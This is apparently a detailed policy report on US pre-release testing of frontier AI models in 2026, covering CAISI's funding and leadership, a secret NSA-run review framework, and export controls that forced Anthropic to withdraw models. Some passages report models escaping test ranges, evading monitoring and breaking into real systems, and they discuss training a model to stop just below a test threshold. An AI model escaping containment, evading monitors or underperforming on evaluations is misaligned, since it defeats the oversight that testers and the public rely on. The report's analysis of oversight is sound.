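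A model that escaped from a test range at an intelligence agency might also reach classified systems, and if it broke into a private company, the government would be responsible. Even AISI, a well-funded government tester, had to tighten its controls on internet access after an incident in August. Test sites should also keep real passwords off their machines, because models used exposed login details to get into some real systems over the summer.

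Isolation makes a test less realistic, however. Real attackers can download tools and look up manuals, so a model tested without internet access may do worse than it would when attackers use it. Testers can copy the tools and manuals the model is likely to need onto the test network beforehand, but this takes staff time for every new test.

In October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or did other unexpected things (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). That number covers many kinds of behaviour, not just break-ins, but it suggests that test sites should expect escape attempts.

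### CAISI's record and resources

CAISI has done better at getting models than at getting money or keeping leaders.

| Need | CAISI's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Near-final model | Five developers have agreed to share unreleased models |
| Reduced safeguards | Developers often provide such versions |
| Computing power | The budget could cover many runs on practice networks, but far fewer large searches |
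| Developer's own results | Each company decides what to share |
| Skilled and cleared staff | Staff have left, but other agencies contribute experts |
| Realistic targets | Mostly ordinary IT, including one of AISI's ranges |
| Isolation and protection from theft | CAISI can test in classified settings with other agencies |
| Freedom to report bad news | Public reports had stopped by November |

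CAISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The last three joined in May 2026. Meta was not among the five, although SecureWorld concluded at the time that every major American frontier developer was now taking part.

By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a lot for a small agency, but the count doesn't show how long testers spent on each model.

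For classified work, CAISI draws on a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members come from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and several departments, including Defense and Energy. They can supply knowledge and clearances that CAISI's staff lack, but they also have other jobs.

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). On 25 June a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

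Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He conceded that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, citing two unnamed sources, reports that a procedural rule had stopped the attempts to add money.

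The cap could matter as much as the money. CAISI can rent computing power as soon as it has the funds, but finding someone who can build a realistic industrial range, and getting that person a security clearance, takes much longer.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April it hired Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that he was out after four days. According to SecureWorld, White House officials had objected to his ties to Anthropic, although he had moved across the country and given up his shares in the company to take the job.

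Burns's ties to a company he would have to test were a reasonable concern, but he had given up his shares in it. Much of the expertise CAISI needs is inside the companies it tests, and other researchers at those companies may decide not to apply if having worked for one of them can end a career at CAISI in four days.

Chris Fall replaced Burns but resigned in July, after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would run CAISI in the meantime. By 8 November, CAISI still had no permanent head, and the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

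That month, two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the government had asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but a tester who reports to the White House may find it harder to report a result that would delay a release the president wants.

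### Whether CAISI can still publish

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources in reporting that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models. Gizmodo described the instruction as a pause while the government implemented the June executive order. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) also reported the instruction but relied on the Journal, so it is not independent confirmation.

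CAISI still published at least two assessments in July. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese open-weight model, is dated 8 July. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, and CAISI updated it on 12 August.

These publications show that there was no complete halt in June, but both assessed Chinese models that people could already use. Either the instruction did not cover foreign models or officials made exceptions for these two. Neither publication disclosed a pre-release result for an American model, and an unfavorable result of that kind would test CAISI's freedom most.

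Members of both parties have objected. In a June letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had shown publicly how Chinese models compare with American ones (Senator Budd's office, 2026). On 13 August, Khanna (2026), a House Democrat, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

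ABC News reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The White House had declared the testing framework complete on 3 August, so if the pause was meant to last only until the order was in force, the reason for it had largely gone. The pause, which was at first partial, therefore seems to have become general.

CAISI can still give secret results to other agencies, and those results could lead to a delayed release or stronger safeguards. But the public can't tell whether a developer released a model because the tests went well or despite poor results.

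### What AISI, the NSA and CISA add

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. This total can't be compared directly with CAISI's 40 evaluations, because testers can evaluate one model several times. The Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. The House bill's $20 million would still be about a quarter of that.

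AISI has built several practice networks, and the joint test of Kimi K3 ran on one of them. It also continues to publish test results, including those for OpenAI's newest models in December.

But AISI depends on American companies for access to most of the strongest models, and they don't have to cooperate, however large its budget is. AISI had the staff and ranges to test Mythos 5.1 before release, but Anthropic decided not to let it. AISI can test an open-weight model without the developer's help, but only once anyone can download it.

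The NSA has buildings made for classified work and a large, security-cleared workforce with experience of real intrusions, which are what CAISI most lacks. But the NSA is much less suited to telling the public what it finds.

CISA knows the operators that would have to act on a warning, but it is poorly equipped to help with testing. In June 2026 the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wrote that the administration had forced out nearly all of CISA's senior career officials, on top of wider staff cuts. The agency had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office. The White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by a further $700 million, seventy times CAISI's annual funding.

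### Borrowing capacity from outside

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as assessors. Universities or nonprofits run these centres for the government under long-term contracts. The proposal names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

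The proposal responds to the NSA director's power to both set the threshold for government review and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The centres would provide that check, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services through a similar arrangement called FedRAMP.

The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers, but they still depend on their government sponsors. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A centre that gets much of its income from the Pentagon could find it awkward to give an Anthropic model a good report.

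Another assessor also adds cost and delay, and the government has at most 30 days to test a model. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this but considers the cost manageable, because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The Software Engineering Institute may have less spare capacity than this suggests, because it already handles Gold Eagle's vulnerability reports and, according to Katie Moussouris, is short of analysts. The centres could shorten the delay by preparing their tests in advance and starting work on the same day as the NSA.

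Cantwell and Rounds want more organizations to do the testing. CAISI, the Energy Department and its national laboratories would be able to test models for serious security risks, and qualified private testers would add to the government's capacity.

Some private testers now work inside the companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, much the same access as its own employees have. The company compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

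In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Even with these limits, they have clearer rights to publish than CAISI appears to have had since June.

Embedded evaluators can start work long before a government review begins, and the company does not have to send its model anywhere, which lowers the risk of theft. But unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these evaluators work at the company's invitation, and the company helps decide what they examine. A delay in publication could matter a great deal if it lasted past the model's release.

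Embedded evaluators would not replace hacking tests. Hurel and colleagues say METR measures how well models carry out long, general tasks, while Apollo looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity and has tested OpenAI's models, is not among OpenAI's four embedded assessors. An embedded evaluator could alert CAISI early to a model that seems unusually capable, if the company's terms allow it. The government would still need its own hacking experts and practice networks, and someone with clearance to compare test results with the classified threshold.

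## Which models are tested: the unpublished American framework

The American scheme for reviewing AI models before release applies to "covered frontier models," but the public can't see how the government decides which models qualify. President Trump created the label in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026 and left the threshold to a classified process. Two months later, officials finished a framework that reportedly limits the label to closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. People briefed on the text say it doesn't clearly define either of the last two criteria, so a developer with a strong new model may not know whether the government expects to review it.

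### Section 3 of the order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the scheme. They had to consult several White House officials and NIST. CAISI does not appear in the section.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes covered. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

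The government previously relied on computing power thresholds, according to *New AI Executive Order*, a guide for developers by the law firm Jenner & Block. Before training starts, a developer can estimate how much computing power a model will need, but it can't measure the model's hacking ability until the model exists. Even then, it can't compare its results with a classified threshold, so it depends on the government, which may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." Hacking ability is still the better measure of danger, because improved training methods can produce the same ability with less computing power.

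The NSA director makes the decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, though the order's wording leaves some doubt about which decision this is. The sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows a clause about determining the threshold, so it may refer only to that. The Federation of American Scientists reads it as also giving the director the final decision on each model. The order names nobody else to make that decision.

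Section 3(b) describes a voluntary framework with three parts:

- Developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. The order sets no deadline for an answer.
- They can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order requires protection against leaks and theft, but it does not specify whether testers get the weights or a version without safeguards.
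- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure. The order gives no criteria for choosing them.

The 30 days end when partners receive the model, and the order sets no minimum time between that day and the public launch. A developer could give a model to a company that makes hospital records software on Monday and release it to the public on Tuesday.

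Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." An analysis in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing law or a new one passed by Congress. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section nevertheless creates what a mandatory system would need most, a government test for dangerous abilities. If Congress later made reviews compulsory, the NSA would already have the test. Section 3(c) does not settle whether companies can refuse a review in practice now.

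Under a standard clause, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order, and neither can a utility that fails to become a trusted partner.

### What people who saw the August framework report

On 4 August, the day after a White House official declared the framework complete, officials went over it with companies. More than ten sent representatives, according to the Chinese business news report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). But *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the text.

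Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so companies have to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had an advantage because they had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, Fortune (2026) reported, citing Politico.

Nearly everything known about the contents comes from unnamed people. The main source is Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*.

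| Reported feature | Basis |
|---|---|
| Seven pages, dated 31 July 2026 | A government list of records, produced in a lawsuit |
| Covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Unnamed people briefed on the meetings |
| Does not clearly define either phrase | Unnamed sources of Axios and Nolan |
| Does not restrict open models after their release | Unnamed sources |
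| Requires secure storage and detailed logs of who uses the model | Unnamed sources |
| Limits employees' access during the review | Unnamed sources, who did not specify whose employees |
| Has officials from several offices carry out the review | Unnamed sources |
| Has no procedure for public incident reports | Unnamed sources |

These accounts are broadly consistent, but the sources could not take the text with them, so the exact wording they reported is uncertain. Axios and Nolan may also have spoken to some of the same people. One Axios source said the government's definition of a frontier model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean."

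The reported conditions do not fit the order well. A classified score for hacking ability is a fixed standard, while "state-of-the-art" changes with every new release. If the NSA set its threshold at the level Claude Mythos Preview reached in April, the order would cover every model that later reached that level. If a model also had to be state-of-the-art, Mythos Preview itself might no longer qualify by December, although it could do a hospital as much harm as before.

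"National security risks" could also include more than hacking, the only ability mentioned in the order. The framework may reconcile the two tests, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This makes it more likely that the government tests the same model customers will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix a problem.

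### Five hard cases

No public source addresses the last two cases in the table, so the answers for those cases are based on the wording of the order and the reported definition.

| Case | Under the order | Under the reported August text |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Could be covered | Not covered |
| Foreign model | Could be covered if its developer volunteers | Closed models might be covered |
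| Model used only inside its developer | The developer can ask, but no release date sets the 30 days | Unclear |
| Weaker model with a strong scaffold | Depends on how the NSA tests it | Probably not covered |
| Update to a released model | Not mentioned | Unknown |

Leaving out open-weight models creates the largest gap, because nobody can recall them once they are released. One of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 in some of AISI's December tests. Under the reported text, the government would review a closed model with that ability but not an open one, even if both came from American companies.

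The administration's reasons seem to be partly economic. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials appear to fear control of AI by a few closed developers more than they fear Chinese competition. Developers trying to catch up also face fewer obstacles if they release open models. But the government could test American models before release and still keep its promise about released models, because the review would not restrict a model that people had already downloaded. According to Nolan, companies that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model.

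The exclusion may not last. *高* reported that officials said it applied for now, and a day after the meeting, The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that the administration was considering changing it.

A foreign developer could volunteer, because the order does not limit the framework to American companies. A European company with a closed model might volunteer to win American customers. Chinese developers have much less reason to volunteer, and their strongest models are mostly open. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them.

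The government has considered other measures against Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an official warning against using them. One proposal would have let American companies host these models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Such rules could keep a Chinese model out of an American hospital's software, but they would not stop a criminal abroad from downloading the model and using it to attack the hospital.

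A model that a developer uses only internally can also be dangerous. OpenAI had not released the stronger of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July. A developer can ask about a model under development, but the order's 30 days are counted back from a planned release to partners, so a review has no set dates if the developer plans no such release.

Nolan thinks the reported limit on employees' access may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, it would restrict internal use for up to 30 days, but only for a model the developer had chosen to submit. Anthropic's staff used an early Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement, and a rule that applied only during the review might have left much of that period uncovered.

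A strong scaffold can make a weaker model much more capable, as the AgentFlow comparison showed. The order refers to the capabilities of "AI models" without specifying which scaffold the NSA should use. If the NSA used a poor scaffold, a model might score below a threshold that it would exceed with a good one.

The reported definition makes this problem worse, because a weaker model isn't state-of-the-art no matter what it can do with a scaffold. The company that builds the scaffold may not develop models, so it would have nothing to submit. Testing every combination of model and scaffold would be impractical, since anyone can write a new scaffold after a model is released. The NSA could instead test each model with the best scaffold available.

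It is hard to decide which updates to test because a model's version number is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's. Exempting small updates could miss a change like that, but covering all of them would send the NSA many versions with no meaningful change.

A developer can also make a model more dangerous without changing its weights, by loosening its safeguards. If Anthropic removed the extra restrictions on Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, the public could use more of the model's ability. But the ability itself would not change, so a threshold based only on ability would not trigger a new review.

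### Incidents before release

The framework has no procedure for companies to tell the public about real-world harm caused by a model they have not yet released, according to Axios' sources. The sources did not rule out confidential reports to the government.

No federal law defines an AI incident or specifies who should investigate one and how quickly. Axios reports that state laws would not cover an event like the Hugging Face break-in. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but the regulators don't have to publish everything they receive.

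In August, OpenAI voluntarily published a 37-page report on the break-in. On the same day, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' work. OpenAI had invited the evaluators and could have chosen not to. If a model under test broke into a company that makes hospital software, a hospital using that software would find out only if the model's developer or the software company chose to tell it.

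### The arguments over secrecy

Officials have said little about why they won't publish the framework. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. The Daily Signal reported two defences of the decision: national security and the fact that the document was still changing.

The best argument for secrecy is that publishing details of the test could help developers evade it and help attackers. If the NSA announced that a model is covered once it completes 20 of the 32 steps on a practice network, a developer could train its model to stop at 19. The test tasks might also contain working exploits for unpatched flaws, and a detailed list of the skills that worry the NSA could show attackers where defences are weak.

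These are good reasons to keep the tasks and exact scores secret, but they don't justify hiding the whole framework. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that wants to avoid a review can choose not to ask for one. Gaming the test would mainly tempt a company that wanted both the government's goodwill and an early launch. OpenAI and AISI both publish information about how they assess models without giving attackers a usable method. OpenAI describes its top threshold for hacking ability in general terms, and AISI describes its practice networks and publishes models' results.

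Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepts that the government may need to classify the benchmark, but he told The Daily Signal, "There is no good reason to hide how the program works." An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing whether an update needs a new review or how a developer can appeal. If the document is still changing, the government can publish a dated version and replace it later.

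The case for hiding the names of trusted partners is stronger, since a thief could use them to find a company that holds an unreleased model. But the government could publish the criteria for choosing partners without naming them. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish such criteria and to base eligibility on the work an organisation does.

Critics' most serious objection is that nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. Defenders can reply that the NSA director has to consult other officials and that several offices reportedly take part in the review, though those officials all work for the same president. Outsiders could question June's export controls on Anthropic largely because the company described the jailbreak that led to them.

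The NSA's power to both set and apply the standard adds to this risk. If the NSA set the threshold too high, its own reviews would show that few models were covered, and no independent body would check the threshold. However, the NSA has the staff and experience to do both jobs, and dividing them could slow a review. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models instead.

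Secrecy may also favour large companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. According to Semafor, people in the industry worry that companies that were not briefed will not volunteer for a review because they know too little about it.

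Many smaller companies have models too weak to be covered by the framework, so the secrecy has little direct effect on them. It does more harm to a company just behind the leaders, which has to guess whether its next model is covered, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic helped edit the rules. Customers may also come to prefer models they regard as "government-approved," Nolan notes, even if those models are no safer.

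Allied governments also have to guess what the framework says, unless the United States has briefed them privately, which it may have done. Axios could not establish whether any of them might qualify as trusted partners. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. No public evidence links the framework to Anthropic's decision not to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release.

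### The fight to see the text

On 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask for its rules (U.S. Senate, 2026). Their nine questions included how a company could challenge a decision, whether outside experts could help with the benchmark, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability. They gave the administration 30 days to reply and urged it to work with Congress on a public framework set in law.

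The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June export controls. That reflects investors' expectations but doesn't show whether customers switched. They also cited Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July break-in because American models refused to help. Publishing the framework would not solve that problem, which comes from the models' safeguards.

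Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. The Act lets anyone ask for federal records but exempts some kinds. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the information loses its value within weeks, because each new model may go through the secret process before a court can rule. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold, so its position is close to Chilson's.

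In September the government released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who took part in the discussions. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request covering the text of the framework, the trusted partners, the legal authority for the scheme, and the terms on which AI companies join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse.

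Two other Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, pressed the administration in late September and early October. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that their second letter focused on industry influence. Citing press reports, the senators wrote that a draft from May would have required government testing and let officials block a model, until executives from leading AI companies objected. According to *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese news report by 李, the senators asked to receive by 19 October the drafts, a 31-item questionnaire sent to industry, and an explanation of what happens when a model fails.

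On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the records covered by the narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported the refusal in early November and noted that it came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's summary of the government's letter, lists what it withheld:

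- the seven-page framework, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft executive order dated 24 May;
- 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model before release.

The emails run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began approving partners before they finished the framework and continued afterwards. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists. This suggests that officials may consider only organisations that are already customers of an AI developer, and few rural hospitals or small water utilities are likely to be. The order separately directs CISA to help such operators get access to covered models "where appropriate," but the list of records doesn't show whether any have received it.

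The draft order is the only record the government identified about the scheme's legal authority. It dates from three days after Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft and nine days before he signed the final order. A draft can't authorise anything by itself, though it may contain useful legal discussion.

The government's main reason for withholding the framework is also hard to reconcile with an earlier official statement. On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone," which Protect Democracy took as an admission that the framework was not classified. In October, the government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified national security information and said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage."

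Officials may have classified the text after August, or classified only parts of it. But the government also said that it could not separate out any part of the 60 pages for release, which is hard to believe because officials had shown the document to a room of company representatives. Officials may have had good reasons to trust those representatives with it, but other developers could learn from even a heavily redacted version whether their models are covered.

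As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons. A judge could order the government to release some or all of the text, or accept the exemptions and leave any disclosure to the White House or Congress.

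## Voluntary testing and the power to stop a release

American law clearly lets the government ask a developer for an unreleased model, but does not clearly let it demand the model, delay its release or force its withdrawal afterwards. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI held back three more at officials' request. Critics argue that these steps turned voluntary testing into licensing, but the White House denies this.

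### Four separate powers

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can find flaws in hospital records software. The government might ask to test the model, or it might order the developer to hand it over for testing, delay the launch, or withdraw the model after launch. A government can have any of these powers without the others. If it had guaranteed access but no power over the release, it could warn hospitals but not stop the launch. If it could only withdraw models, it might not act until attackers had used one.

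| Power | Position in American law | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a model | Clear | CAISI's agreements with five developers |
| Require access for testing | No statute clearly provides it | No public case |
| Delay a release | No general power | GPT-5.6, by request |
| Withdraw a released model | Disputed use of export law | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

President Biden's 2023 order came closest to the second power. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the largest models to report their test results, but it did not require them to hand over the models.

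The government also has influence as a customer. On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A company that wants federal contracts has a reason to agree to an official request, even if it could legally refuse.

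### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. The US government had already helped to test Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours testing them without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once.

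Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), Amazon told Anthropic about the problem, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call on another subject. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

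The next day, the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic.

The letter did not bar Americans from using the two models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut both off for everyone. Chatham House reported that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost it days later.

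The letter cited national security but did not explain the specific concern. Officials and unnamed sources have since given several reasons:

- **The jailbreak.** David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said it could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it.
- **Chinese access.** A source told Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.
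- **The partner list.** The government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. By its account, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.
- **Time to prepare.** An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

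All four may have played a part, but a better safeguard on Fable would fix only the first. It would not help if the wrong organisation already had Mythos.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). He also said other departments had not formally reviewed the letter, because the rules did not require it. On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

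Anthropic's later tests support its objection that the jailbreak was minor. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let named American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to work alongside its testers, and computing power for their research.

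Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer that sued over the order, points out that his letter set no criteria for reimposing them and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. These gaps matter to any business that relies on the models, not just the firm's client.

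The government had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, so earlier testing alone would not have prevented this dispute. Officials and Anthropic had not agreed on a rule for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are working with Anthropic on its draft jailbreak scale, but the scale would not bind the Commerce Department.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

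The Commerce Department can notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. It had mostly used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

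The main legal problem with treating access to Fable as an export is that users receive answers while the model stays on the developer's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

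The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Under the export rules, giving a foreign national in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

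Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible and suggests another argument for it. Some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contained the information needed to build an attack tool. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

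The order's breadth is a second problem. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter required a licence for every foreign national, including Canadian civilians. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground."

Courts usually defer to the government on export controls, so it might still have won. No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had also asked Lutnick for his legal basis and technical evidence, in a letter published on 18 June by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether the department had tested other companies' models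 against the same standard.

Export law fits a model's weights much better, because a company that sends them abroad hands over the technology itself. The government therefore has a stronger case for stopping a developer from giving its weights to a foreign company than for stopping the launch of a hosted model at home. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied with the letter and kept serving Americans, including any who were criminals.

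### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give its next model only to partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability. Officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

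OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, to around 20 organisations, a number given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users. OpenAI also limited Terra to the preview, although it described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

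CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and the three models went on sale to the public two days later. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent and said the company had made many changes during the talks.

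A White House official rejected the word "clearance," according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The official said, "No such permission is required or granted," and added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official also described the tests and meetings as voluntary.

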